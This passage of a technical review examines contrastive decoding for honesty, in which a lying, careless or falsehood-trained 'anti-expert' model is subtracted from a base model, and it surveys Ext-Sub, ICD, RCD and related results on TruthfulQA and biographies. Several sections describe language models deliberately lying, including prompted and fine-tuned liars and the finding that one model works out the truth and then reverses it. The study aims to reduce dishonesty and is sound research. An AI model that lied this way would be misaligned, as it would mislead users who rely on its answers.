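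The ratio reflects any difference between the models, whatever its cause. For toxicity, "the toxic model probably wrote this" was a good substitute for "this is toxic" because Liu and colleagues trained their expert and anti-expert on comments from the same source. For honesty, how well "the lying model probably wrote this" substitutes for "this is a lie" depends on the lying model.

### Why a competent liar is informative

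Suppose a model answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks neutrally for the capital of Australia, which counts here as knowing the answer. In this conversation, something makes it favor Sydney, and it assigns probabilities of 0.30 to Canberra, 0.60 to Sydney and 0.10 to Melbourne. The table shows the effect of subtracting different anti-experts at a strength of 1. All the numbers are invented.

| Anti-expert | Its probabilities (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne) | Canberra afterwards | Sydney afterwards |
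|---|---|---|---|
| Liar that knows the answer | 0.02, 0.80, 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Careless persona | 0.25, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Model with the same distribution as the base model | 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Model that guesses at random | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Liar that believes the capital is Sydney | 0.80, 0.02, 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the knowledgeable liar, Canberra's weight is $0.30^2/0.02 = 4.5$, Sydney's is $0.60^2/0.80 = 0.45$ and Melbourne's is about 0.06, so Canberra gets 90% of the total. With the careless persona, the weights are 0.36, 0.60 and 0.07 in the same order, so Sydney still has the largest weight.

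The liar helps so much because it has to know the truth to avoid it. Psychiatrists use the same fact to catch people who feign disability. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who answered "I do not know" even to single-digit sums. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set every time in more than ten trials. Someone who couldn't add would have been right about half the time and would have had only a $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.1%, chance of guessing wrong ten times in a row, so his wrong answers were strong evidence that he could do the sums.

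Language models can lie this well too. In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat simple statements to mark as true or false. It was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest prompts, and often less than 5% of the time with the best lying prompts. Guessing would give 50%. They also trained simple classifiers to read from the model's activations whether a statement was true. In the early and middle layers, some classifiers trained under an honest prompt were up to 90% accurate under a lying prompt. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10%, which means the classifiers were mostly labelling true statements false and false statements true. This fits a model that first works out the answer and then reverses it.

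One objection is that many liars don't lie consistently. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier studies in which about 40% of people told to feign an impairment chose wrong answers, while another 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers so that their scores would look like chance. An anti-expert that mixed its answers this way would be much less useful. If the liar in the table behaved like the base model half the time, its probabilities would be 0.16, 0.70 and 0.14, and subtracting it would raise Canberra only to 49%.

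But an anti-expert doesn't have to fool an examiner, and researchers can choose one that lies reliably. Prompts alone may not produce such a model. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) reports that 17 direct instructions to lie often worked on GPT-3.5 and two smaller models, but not very reliably, whereas fine-tuned models lied very reliably. Contrast can also work with one question because it uses probabilities, while Tsuji saw only choices in the coin test and needed ten of them.

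The lie may also not appear at the token where one would expect it. When Campbell and colleagues told the model to lie about a true statement, it tended to begin with "False!". When they told it to lie about a false one, it tended to begin with filler such as "That's simple!" and say "true" later. Its scores for the first token therefore favoured "False" in both cases. They fixed this by supplying the opening words of the reply. Contrast partly avoids the problem because it applies at every token, so it should catch the lie wherever it appears. There is less to subtract when a reply misleads through selection and emphasis, since each word may be one that an honest speaker would also use.

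### Why carelessness is harder to subtract

Lyu, Chen and colleagues derived a condition for contrast to remove a falsehood in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024). Take one false token and one true one. After subtraction the true token must have the higher score:

$$(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{true}} - \alpha z^-_{\text{true}} \;>\; (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{false}} - \alpha z^-_{\text{false}}$$

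Rearranging gives

$$z^-_{\text{false}} - z^-_{\text{true}} \;>\; \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,\big(z_{\text{false}} - z_{\text{true}}\big)$$

Subtraction shifts the answer toward the truth only if the anti-expert favors the falsehood more strongly than the base model does. To make the true answer the more likely one at a strength of 1, the anti-expert's logit difference between the false and true answers must be more than twice the base model's, so its probability ratio must exceed the square of the base model's. The base model gives Sydney twice the probability of Canberra, so the anti-expert's ratio must exceed 4. The liar's ratio is 40, which is enough. The careless persona's is 2.4, so subtracting it makes Canberra more likely than before but still less likely than Sydney.

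At a higher strength, subtraction can work with a smaller difference between the two models. At a strength of 4, the careless persona brings Canberra to 50% and Sydney down to 48%. But this also multiplies every other difference between the models by 4, including differences in style and random quirks.

The contrast is weak because a careless persona still uses most of what the model knows. Suppose the base model's preference for Canberra over Sydney, measured in logits, is $k - b$, where $k$ comes from its knowledge and $b$ from whatever pulls it towards Sydney. A persona that has the same pull but uses only a fraction $c$ of the knowledge has a preference of $ck - b$. Subtracting the persona's preference from the base model's leaves $(1-c)k$. If the persona uses nine-tenths of the knowledge, only a tenth of $k$ is left to amplify. A liar uses its knowledge in reverse, so $c$ is negative,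 and at $c = -1$ the difference is $2k$. Preferences in real models won't divide so neatly into two parts, but whatever the base model and the persona share will still cancel.

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found it in models that answer questions about images. They studied three popular methods, each of which subtracts a different impaired copy of the model: one that sees a noisy image, one that gets a misleading role instruction, and one that keeps only the least informative parts of the image. They asked a small model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, 9,000 questions about whether an object was in a picture, and looked at the cases where it answered "yes". If contrast worked as intended, it would push the wrong "yes" answers towards "no" more than the right ones.

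The size of the push hardly depended on whether the answer was wrong. With the noisy image, it separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.52, where chance is 0.5. The other two methods scored 0.64 and 0.69, but whether the answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in the push. The misleading instruction, which is the closest of the three to a careless persona, moved wrong answers towards "no" by 0.17 logits on average and right answers by 0.06, while the typical answer was more than 3 logits from the boundary. The activations of the copy with the misleading instruction still showed very clearly whether the object was present, so this information was on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancelled.

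The methods could still raise test scores without using this knowledge. The model alone was 85.5% accurate, and adding one constant to its "yes" score on every question raised that to 86.9%, higher than any of the three methods. When the models wrote captions, greedy decoding produced fewer invented objects than any of the contrastive methods. Random noise of similar size worked as well as the contrast or better. Anyone testing a careless anti-expert should include these controls.

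The random guesser in the table shows another way carelessness can produce misleading results. If an anti-expert is only less confident about everything than the base model, subtracting it makes the base model more confident about everything, exactly as lowering the temperature would. Subtracting the guesser at a strength of 1 has the same effect as halving the temperature. This favours the answer that was already most likely, which here is Sydney.

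All three of Bendre and colleagues' anti-experts were handicapped, and none reversed its answers, so the results aren't evidence against using a lying model as an anti-expert. They also examined the internals of only one model. Still, their findings are strong evidence that making a copy of a model worse at a task doesn't by itself make it a useful anti-expert.

### When the models differ in other ways

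Theoretical work on contrast mostly concerns weak anti-experts, and it shows how much depends on the two models making similar mistakes. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *EpiCoDe*, compare each model's logits with those of an ideal model. They treat the base model's errors as random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon$, and the anti-expert's as $k$ times larger, with $k > 1$. Contrast of strength $\alpha$ then has an error of

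$$(1+\alpha)\,\delta - \alpha\,\delta^-$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta^-$ are the two models' errors. If the anti-expert always makes the base model's mistakes, only larger, the standard deviation falls to $(1-\alpha(k-1))\,\epsilon$, as long as $\alpha(k-1)$ is no more than 1. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, it rises to $\sqrt{(1+\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2k^2}\,\epsilon$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $k = 2$, the error halves in the first case and grows by 80% in the second. At these settings, the correlation between the two models' errors must exceed 0.75 for contrast to help at all.

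Research on image generators suggests the same. These systems often use the same subtraction, with a worse version of the generator as the anti-expert. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) says the two models need "compatible degradations", meaning that the worse version must have the same weaknesses to a greater degree. For example, subtracting a model damaged by randomly disabling some of its units did not improve a model damaged by noisy inputs.

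This theory explains what subtraction does when the base model lacks knowledge. If the anti-expert is the same model under a different prompt, it may make the same errors to the same degree. Then $k = 1$, and subtraction changes nothing, as in the third row of the table. If the anti-expert is a different model that also lacks the knowledge, its guesses may be unrelated to the base model's, in which case subtracting them adds noise.

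The theory fits liars less well because it assumes errors with a mean of zero. A good liar's error on the true answer is always negative, so subtracting it raises that answer's score. The liar needs to share the base model's beliefs and reverse them, but it doesn't need to share the base model's mistakes.

The anti-expert should also share almost everything else with the base model. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding by Extrapolating the Probabilities* that subtraction reverses any bias peculiar to the anti-expert. If the anti-expert's training text mentioned Biden more often than the base model's did, subtraction will favour Trump, and the output may name the wrong president for 2020 to 2024. A lying persona could introduce similar differences. If it writes more confidently than the base model, subtraction will remove some confident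 wording along with the lies, and the text may look more honest because it is more hedged.

The usual remedy is to add an honest expert, so that the habits it shares with the dishonest one cancel, as they did in the toxicity experiments. Running the same model under two prompts that differ only in whether they ask for honesty or lies would come even closer to isolating dishonesty. If so, dishonesty may be easier to suppress than toxicity, because any model that follows instructions can provide a matched pair without further training.

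### Why nobody can identify a lie from the text alone

Whether a statement is a lie depends on how it relates to what the speaker believes. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is a lie if the speaker believes the capital is Canberra and wants to mislead, but an honest mistake if the speaker believes it is Sydney. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves the word "lie" for false answers to questions whose answer the model knows.

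An anti-expert trained to lie will lie about its own beliefs, even when they are false. In the last row of the table, the anti-expert believes that Australia's capital is Sydney, so it lies by saying Canberra. Subtracting it raises the probability of Sydney to 99%. This makes the base model more honest if it also believes that the capital is Sydney, in that it now states its false belief more firmly. But if the base model knows that the capital is Canberra, the subtraction makes it contradict its own belief.

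For this reason the anti-expert should normally be a copy of the base model. The toxicity method could use a small anti-expert to steer a larger model, which was one of its main attractions, but a small dishonest model can't avoid truths it doesn't know. Campbell and colleagues also found smaller versions of Llama 2 much harder to make lie, even though they had chosen statements that the smallest version could judge correctly.

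Toxicity isn't fully visible in the text either. A slur may be an attack from one speaker and a term of solidarity from another, and Liu and colleagues name reclaimed slurs as something future systems should handle. Toxicity classifiers also misjudge dialects. So the premise that a reader can judge the fault from the text is only roughly true of toxicity.

Most threats and insults, though, would be harmful from almost any speaker, so a fixed anti-expert can handle them correctly. But no sentence is a lie from every possible speaker. For example, a reader can't tell whether "I have checked these figures" is a lie without knowing what the writer did.

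A better objection is that capable models have learned most of the same simple facts. Nearly all have learned, for example, that no zoo keeps living mammoths. For such facts, an anti-expert that states falsehoods is almost the same as one that lies, so a single anti-expert might work for many models. On questions where models differ, however, a borrowed anti-expert would make answers more accurate but less honest, or reduce both accuracy and honesty.

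Careless falsehoods also differ from model to model. Simhi and colleagues found that detectors for such errors worked better when trained on a model's own mistakes than on a generic set that mixed these errors with ones caused by ignorance. A careless anti-expert taken from another model would probably make different errors from the model being corrected.

Falsehood, unlike lying, doesn't depend on the speaker. The statement "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whichever model generates it. One anti-expert for false statements could therefore work with many base models, provided that someone identifies the false statements to train it on.

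### Whether the truth is still a candidate

Almost any harmless word can replace an insult, but a factual question may have only one right answer. In the example, Canberra starts with half the probability of the leading token, so it passes the plausibility constraint. Suppose stronger pressure raises Sydney to 0.90 and leaves 0.05 each for Canberra and Melbourne. A rule that keeps tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top one now requires 0.09, so it removes Canberra. The DExperts rule, which adds the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 90%, keeps only Sydney. Under either rule, subtracting a dishonest model's predictions can't restore Canberra, however reliably that model can identify the right answer.

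Even without the constraint, Canberra would reach only 11% with the knowledgeable liar and a strength of 1, and it would need a strength of about 3.6 to overtake Sydney. At that strength, tokens with negligible probability but unusual ratios can dominate, as "NetMessage" did in the earlier example. Contrast is therefore likely to work best on lies where the model still gives the true answer a substantial probability, and worst on those it tells under heavy pressure.

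The truth has more chances to appear in a longer reply, because it only has to be a candidate at one of the points where the reply could turn towards it. A sentence that begins with Sydney, for example, can still go on to say that Sydney is the largest city and that the capital is Canberra. Careless falsehoods should also meet this requirement fairly well, since the model has learned the right answer and nothing pushes it strongly towards a wrong one.

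When a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question, the right answer may be among the candidates only by luck, and contrast can't pick it out. The model can still reply honestly with "I don't know", but subtraction will promote that reply only if it is already likely under the base model and unlikely under the anti-expert.

### The limit on information, and an exception

All these cases obey a general limit. Let $Y$ be the right answer, and let $Z$ and $Z^-$ be the logits of the base model and the anti-expert. Any score computed from the logits alone, $f(Z, Z^-)$, satisfies

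$$I\big(Y;\, f(Z, Z^-)\big) \;\le\; I\big(Y;\, Z, Z^-\big)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality. It means that no calculation on the two models' outputs can hold more information about the answer than the outputs themselves.

Contrast can still be more accurate than the base model despite this limit. Subtracting the liar raised the probability of Canberra from 30% to 90% by making better use of knowledge the base model already had. Subtracting a weak anti-expert can do something similar. Chang and colleagues prove that if every token's logit is linear in the logarithm of model size, subtracting a small model from a large one gives the logits of a still larger model. At a strength of 1, the size of this hypothetical model is the large model's size squared, divided by the small model's size. For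 models with 6.9 billion and 70 million parameters, that is about 680 billion parameters.

The extra accuracy comes from assuming that the trend from the small model to the large one continues, which can fail. On a question whose clues point to bees, even the small model may find the right answer, while only the large one also gives much probability to "invertebrates". Contrast can then rank "invertebrates" first because its probability rises with model size. Chang and colleagues call this "obvious blindness". When a dishonest persona replaces the small model, the assumption is that the trend from dishonest to ordinary answers continues toward answers more honest than ordinary, and only experiments can show whether it does.

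*Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) finds that in image generation, subtracting a weaker model can improve the finished pictures while making each individual prediction less accurate. If text behaves similarly, contrast could improve the general quality of a reply without improving the prediction of the one token that states the fact.

Contrast also can't remove a mistake that both models make equally. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only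 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

The exception is an anti-expert trained on labelled falsehoods. The inequality still holds, but $Z^-$ now contains information that the base model lacks, because a person who knew the facts chose the training examples. Subtraction uses that information to rule out false answers. For a yes-or-no question, ruling out one answer identifies the correct one. With four equally likely options, ruling out one raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. This provides about 0.4 bits of information, compared with 2 bits for identifying the right answer.

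Elimination works best when it covers all the wrong answers a model is likely to give. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a model describing a picture of people wrongly favoured "Table". Subtracting a copy given a noisy image changed the answer to "Fork", which was also wrong. Lyu and colleagues instead used descriptions corrected by human annotators to train an "Evil" model to prefer several wrong words over the right one. Subtracting this model reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 50.0% to 41.4%, compared with 48.6% for the noisy-image method. The annotators had looked at the pictures, so their corrections could supply knowledge that the base model didn't have.

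The choice of falsehoods matters too. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that models learned far more from plausible wrong answers than from implausible ones, and that the plausible ones made them much better at telling right answers from nearly right ones. For a question about the capital of Australia, a list of labels that includes Sydney is therefore more useful than one that includes Paris.

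The exception may not extend far beyond the labelled examples. The models fine-tuned in *How to Catch an AI Liar* also lied on questions they had not seen in training, which suggests they had learned to avoid what they already knew to be true. An anti-expert can't use that skill on a new question whose answer it doesn't know. Labels should therefore be most useful for common misconceptions, because people can list many of them in advance and many models share them.

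## Subtracting models trained to state falsehoods

In *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) used one method to make LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, both less toxic and more truthful. It reduced toxicity more than it improved truthfulness. They subtracted weights instead of logits, and did this once before running the model, so they didn't need a second model to generate text.

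### Separating the fault from the skill

Hu and colleagues trained several LoRA add-ons, each with about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. They trained the expert, which was also the model they wanted to improve, on an ordinary set of instructions and answers. For the anti-expert, they kept the instructions but told ChatGPT to act as a "Lie generator" and write new answers with the facts slightly changed, so that each would seem correct but be wrong. They used a collection of web comments to train another add-on to write toxic replies.

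A model can't lie convincingly unless it writes well, so the add-on trained to lie, the anti-expert, contains much that the expert also needs. Subtracting the whole anti-expert therefore damages the expert. Hu and colleagues' method, Extraction-before-Subtraction (Ext-Sub), is designed to remove only the dishonesty. It compares the two add-ons' weight matrices row by row, pairing each row $v^+$ from the expert with the matching row $v^-$ from the anti-expert.

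1. Scale both rows to length 1 and add them. The sum, $v^\circ$, points midway between the two, and Hu and colleagues treat this direction as the ability that both add-ons share.
2. Split the anti-expert's row into a part that lies along $v^\circ$ and a remainder at right angles to it. The remainder counts as the fault.
3. Subtract the remainder from the expert's row, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$.

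$$v^\circ = \frac{v^+}{|v^+|} + \frac{v^-}{|v^-|}, \qquad v' = v^+ - \lambda\left(v^- - \frac{v^-\cdot v^\circ}{|v^\circ|^2}\,v^\circ\right)$$

Suppose the expert's row is (3, 4) and the anti-expert's is (4, 3). Subtracting the anti-expert's row from the expert's gives (−1, 1), which removes most of what the expert learned. Ext-Sub instead splits the anti-expert's row into a part along the shared direction (1, 1), which is (3.5, 3.5), and a faulty part, which is (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting only the faulty part from the expert's row gives (2.5, 4.5), so the expert keeps its shared part and moves further from the anti-expert.

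It is only a hypothesis that the midpoint represents skill and the rest represents fault, but separating the two clearly protects fluency. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, the expert chose the tortoise. After direct subtraction at a strength of 0.6, it still chose the tortoise and then repeated itself at length. After Ext-Sub at the same strength, it wrote that the tortoise is generally slower, but added that the tortoise might win a long race.

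Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with two sets of instructions, Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. The table gives the share of true answers on TruthfulQA and the share of toxic replies to 200 prompts, with each method at its best strength.

| Instructions and measure | Expert | Anti-expert | Direct subtraction | Ext-Sub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4, true answers | 31.3% | 8.1% | 32.3% | 34.6% |
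| Alpaca-GPT4, toxic replies | 12.5% | 49.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| WizardLM, true answers | 25.0% | 8.0% | 24.8% | 25.5% |
| WizardLM, toxic replies | 14.5% | 49.0% | 16.0% | 10.5% |

With the Alpaca-GPT4 data, Ext-Sub halved the toxic replies but reduced untrue answers by only about a twentieth, from 68.7% to 65.4%. With WizardLM, it gave true answers to about four more questions out of 817.

These scales aren't strictly comparable. ChatGPT judged truth by checking each answer against reference answers, while a classifier scored each reply for toxicity, and those above 0.8 counted as toxic. TruthfulQA consists of questions designed to elicit false answers, whereas half of the toxicity prompts were harmless. The toxicity result is also based on a small number of toxic replies, 25 before subtraction and 12 after.

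A fairer comparison divides each improvement by the gap between the anti-expert and the expert. On Alpaca-GPT4, the lying anti-expert gave 23.2 points fewer true answers than the expert, and Ext-Sub gained 3.3 points, or 14% of that gap. The toxic anti-expert gave 36.5 points more toxic replies than the expert, and Ext-Sub removed 6.5 points, or 18%. This measure removes most of the difference between truthfulness and toxicity on Alpaca-GPT4, but not on WizardLM, where the figures are 3% for truthfulness and 12% for toxicity.

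Hu and colleagues also subtracted both faults from the same model, and removing one didn't hinder removing the other. With the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, toxic replies fell to 5% or 7%, depending on the order of subtraction, and the multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA was slightly higher than when they subtracted only the lying add-on.

### Induce-then-contrast decoding

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, got a much larger improvement by subtracting at the level of outputs, as DExperts does. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a fluent false statement. Their method, induce-then-contrast decoding (ICD), first trains an anti-expert on false statements and then combines its probabilities $P^-$ with the base model's probabilities $P$:

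$$\tilde P \;\propto\; e^{\beta \log P - \log P^-} \;=\; \frac{P^{\beta}}{P^-}$$

With $\beta = 2$, this is the DExperts rule with no expert and a strength of 1. Zhang and colleagues used that setting for writing biographies, with a plausibility constraint that kept only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one. For multiple-choice questions, they set $\beta$ to 1 and removed the constraint.

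The multiple-choice setting is extreme, because only the ratio of the two models' probabilities matters. Suppose the base model gives a misconception a probability of 0.60 and the true answer 0.20, while the anti-expert gives them 0.80 and 0.10. The ratios are 0.75 and 2, so the true answer scores higher even though the base model gives it only a third of the misconception's probability. The same setting would probably be useless for generating text, because nothing would exclude tokens like "NetMessage". A multiple-choice test can't reveal this problem, since the model only scores prewritten options.

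The false statements came from HaluEval, a collection in which ChatGPT had turned correct material into plausible falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had not yet been trained as a chat assistant, on 10,000 false question-and-answer pairs. They then subtracted the fine-tuned model from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The table shows two TruthfulQA scores. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model ranks the best true answer above every false one. MC2 is the average percentage of its probability that the model gives to the true answers combined.

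| Model subtracted from Llama-2-7B-Chat | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 54.6 |
| The same chat model, prompted to lie | 37.9 | 57.8 |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B, with no false data | 41.8 | 60.4 |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B, trained on 1,000 false answers | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| Pretrained Llama-2-7B, trained on 294 of the chat model's own errors | 39.2 | 59.3 |
| A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on false answers | 43.0 | 65.6 |
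| Pretrained Llama-2-7B, trained on 10,000 false answers | 46.3 | 69.1 |

Larger chat models didn't do better on their own. The 13B and 70B versions scored 37.8 and 37.7 on MC1, and subtracting the 7B anti-expert raised them to 48.5 and 51.0. So one anti-expert for false statements can improve several models, including one ten times its size.

ICD needed much more data than the toxicity method. About 650 toxic comments were enough to train a good toxic anti-expert, but 1,000 false answers improved the score by only 1.5 points. With 10,000, the improvement was 8.7 points and the score was still rising. A small toxic anti-expert also worked as well as a large one, whereas shrinking the one trained on falsehoods from 7 billion to 1.3 billion parameters lowered the score by 3.3 points. These differences would make sense if toxicity is largely a matter of recognisable words, while a plausible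 falsehood is different for every question.

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Zhang and colleagues asked the chat model 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia and had people pick out its 294 wrong answers. Training on these worked about as well as training on 1,000 falsehoods from ChatGPT. The format of the training data made little difference to MC1. Anti-experts trained on false summaries and false dialogue raised it to 45.2 and 46.2 respectively, so they must have learned something more general than how to answer questions wrongly.

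### How much the falsehoods contribute

Subtracting the pretrained model without training it on any falsehoods raised MC1 by 4.2 points, nearly half of ICD's full gain. It also beat subtracting the anti-experts trained on 1,000 false answers or 294 real errors. Those anti-experts started from the same pretrained model, so training on a small amount of false data apparently made it a worse anti-expert.

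One explanation is that the pretrained model already serves as an anti-expert. Its MC1 score is only 28.7, so it chooses misconceptions more often than the chat model does. Another is that the subtraction amplifies the chat model's style. Chat training teaches a model to qualify its statements and question false premises, and many of TruthfulQA's true answers do the same. A little fine-tuning on questions and answers might make the anti-expert write more like an assistant, which would reduce the difference in style between the two models. Zhang and colleagues' results can't separate these explanations, but they show that much of the gain doesn't depend on teaching a model to state falsehoods.

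Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence of this in *DHI*, where they try to improve the anti-expert. They object that ICD's anti-expert learns only one wrong answer to each question, although many are possible. They train theirs on true sentences, marking the words that state the fact. It learns to write the rest of the sentence normally, but gets a different training signal on the marked words. They also prevent later words from drawing on the marked ones, so that disturbing the fact doesn't disrupt the rest of the sentence.

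A parameter $\alpha$ sets the training signal for the marked words. At $\alpha = 0$ these words are left out of training, so the anti-expert isn't trained towards falsehood. Subtracting the anti-expert still raised MC2 from 54.6 to 68.7, more than three-quarters of the way to the best result, 72.6. It raised MC1 from 37.6 to 39.5, a little under half of the way to 41.9.

The best result, at $\alpha = 0.05$, is also hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues say that a larger $\alpha$ pushes the anti-expert further from the truth. In their published formula, however, the loss on a marked word is

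$$-\log P + (1-\alpha)\log P = -\alpha \log P$$

Training minimizes the loss, so this formula weakly rewards the correct word. Either the formula has a sign error or the best anti-expert was not trained to state falsehoods.

Guo and colleagues' method scored 41.9 on MC1, higher than the 40.5 they list for ICD but lower than the 46.3 Zhang and colleagues reported for ICD. On biographies, 68.1% of statements were correct with Guo and colleagues' method, compared with 66.3% in ICD's published results.

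### What a higher TruthfulQA score means

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics, and it mainly tests for misconceptions. It doesn't measure what a model believes, so we can't tell from a higher score whether the subtraction corrected careless errors or made the model contradict its own false beliefs. These tests also didn't put the models under pressure, so they provide very little evidence about lying.

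ICD's score probably rose because the anti-expert picked up a general tendency, rather than because ICD eliminated the specific falsehoods in its training data. Zhang and colleagues found no exact matches between HaluEval and TruthfulQA, and no shared run of ten words. The same misconception could still appear in both in different wording, but 10,000 falsehoods about other things can't have ruled out many of TruthfulQA's wrong options directly. The tendency could be, for example, avoiding answers it represents as true, favouring popular errors or writing in the style of a made-up answer.

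Style is a concern because patterns in the answer options can reveal which one is right. In 2025 Alex Turner and colleagues showed that a simple decision tree could in principle choose the right option about 80% of the time without seeing the question. A method can therefore raise its multiple-choice score by responding to differences in how people write true and false options. Subtracting an anti-expert trained on falsehoods ChatGPT made up might do this by accident.

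The multiple-choice score also doesn't seem to track how truthful models' written answers are. When Hu and colleagues took the WizardLM expert and subtracted the lying add-on made from Alpaca-GPT4, its multiple-choice (MC1) score rose from 31.3 to 33.9, but its share of true written answers fell from 25.0% to 22.8%.

Written answers bring a different problem, because the scoring tends to count a refusal as fully true. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared contrastive methods in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*. The method that subtracts a 7B chat model from a 13B one had the most true answers, 70.2% compared with 62.9% for ICD, but it declined to answer 30.0% of the time. Only 42.3% of its answers were informative, compared with 77.7% for ICD. They didn't include the unmodified chat model, so these figures don't show whether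 ICD made its written answers more truthful.

### Trivia questions and biographies

Sheng and colleagues also tested these methods on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which are not designed to elicit popular errors. ICD raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 46.5% to 50.9% on TriviaQA and from 23.5% to 26.2% on Natural Questions. This reduced the number of wrong answers by about 8% and 4%, respectively.

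These are close to the shares that carelessness might explain. When Simhi and colleagues gave a newer Llama model persona prompts, about 9% of its wrong answers on TriviaQA, and 6% on Natural Questions, were to questions it had answered correctly before. The comparison is rough, because the models and prompts differ. Some of the gain may also come from the wording of answers, since Sheng and colleagues' accuracy figures sometimes exceed a second score that gives partial credit, and so can't be strict exact matches. Still, the results are about what one would expect if contrast corrected many careless falsehoods but not errors caused by missing knowledge.

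A test of factual text completion is consistent with this. ICD left accuracy unchanged at 65.1% on news articles, where the right completion often depends on details that a model is unlikely to have learned. On Wikipedia passages, ICD raised accuracy slightly, from 57.0% to 57.7%.

The gain on biographies was also small. Zhang and colleagues used FActScore, a benchmark that divides a biography into factual statements and checks each against Wikipedia. For this test they trained the anti-expert on 3,500 biographies that ChatGPT had falsified. ICD raised the share of correct statements from 63.8% to 66.3%. A typical biography contains about 46 statements, so the number of false ones fell from roughly 16.5 to 15.7.

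In one example, the chat model wrote that Vasily Chuikov, a Soviet commander in the Second World War, was born in 1904. With ICD, it gave the correct year, 1900. Llama 2 processes numbers one digit at a time, so the correction only required replacing a "4" with a "0". The plausibility constraint would have excluded the "0" unless the base model already gave it a fairly high probability, so the model seems to have partly learned the correct year already. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the subtraction, the model wrote fluently that Chuikov came from a village called Chukotka and that his friends called him "Professor".

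The more obvious approach, fine-tuning the chat model on 3,500 true biographies, reduced the share of correct statements from 63.8% to 28.7%. It also raised the share of people for whom the model wrote a biography from 37.5% to 99.5%. The training had apparently taught the model to write about anyone, including people it had no information about. Part of the drop in accuracy therefore occurred because the later score covers a harder set of people, most of whom the model had previously declined to write about. Subtraction avoided this side effect, and after it the model still wrote biographies for 36.1% of people.

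### Better and cheaper anti-experts

Sheng and colleagues' own method, regularized contrastive decoding (RCD), trains the anti-expert to give false answers even when its input is slightly altered. During training, the software finds the small change to the numbers representing the question that would make the false answer least likely, applies it, and trains the anti-expert to give the false answer anyway. The aim is for the anti-expert to learn broader patterns of error instead of memorising its examples.

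RCD raised MC1 to 50.1, compared with 46.3 for ICD. On TriviaQA its advantage was much smaller, 51.2% to 50.9%. Sheng and colleagues chose the best training data and the best size of change separately for each benchmark, so the results look better than those a user could expect. When both methods used false question-and-answer pairs, ICD scored higher on MC1, 46.3 to 43.1.

A small mistake in building the anti-expert can make the resulting model much less accurate. When Sheng and colleagues replaced the calculated changes with random ones, MC1 fell to 38.3 and accuracy on the Wikipedia passages fell to 38.9%, far below the unmodified model's 57.0%. Results also differ on whether ICD itself has side effects. Zhang and colleagues found that ICD slightly raised the model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 66.4% to 67.3%. On the harder part of ARC, Sheng and colleagues found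 that ICD lowered the score from 54.8% to 49.8%, while RCD did not lower it.

Running two models is expensive. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Learning from Hallucinations*, measured ICD at 2.2 times the memory and 1.9 times the writing time of the base model. They built the anti-expert into the base model instead, as a small unit beside each of its layers. The layer's output is

$$\text{base output} + \sigma \times \text{unit's output}$$

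The unit pushes the model towards falsehood when $\sigma = 1$ and applies the same push in reverse when $\sigma = -1$. Its training targets were false answers in the first mode and the result of an ICD-style subtraction in the second. This reduced the requirements to 1.4 times the memory and 1.2 times the writing time, but most of the benefit was lost, with MC1 rising from 37.0 to 40.0, compared with 46.3 for ICD.

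The lying mode seems to matter. *ハルシネーションから学ぶ* (門谷, 西田 and 西田, 2026), a later Japanese version of the work, reports that MC1 fell back to 37.1 without the training on false answers. Without the training for the reversed mode, it fell to 36.4, slightly below the unmodified model. The unit therefore had to learn both to state falsehoods and to reverse that ability.

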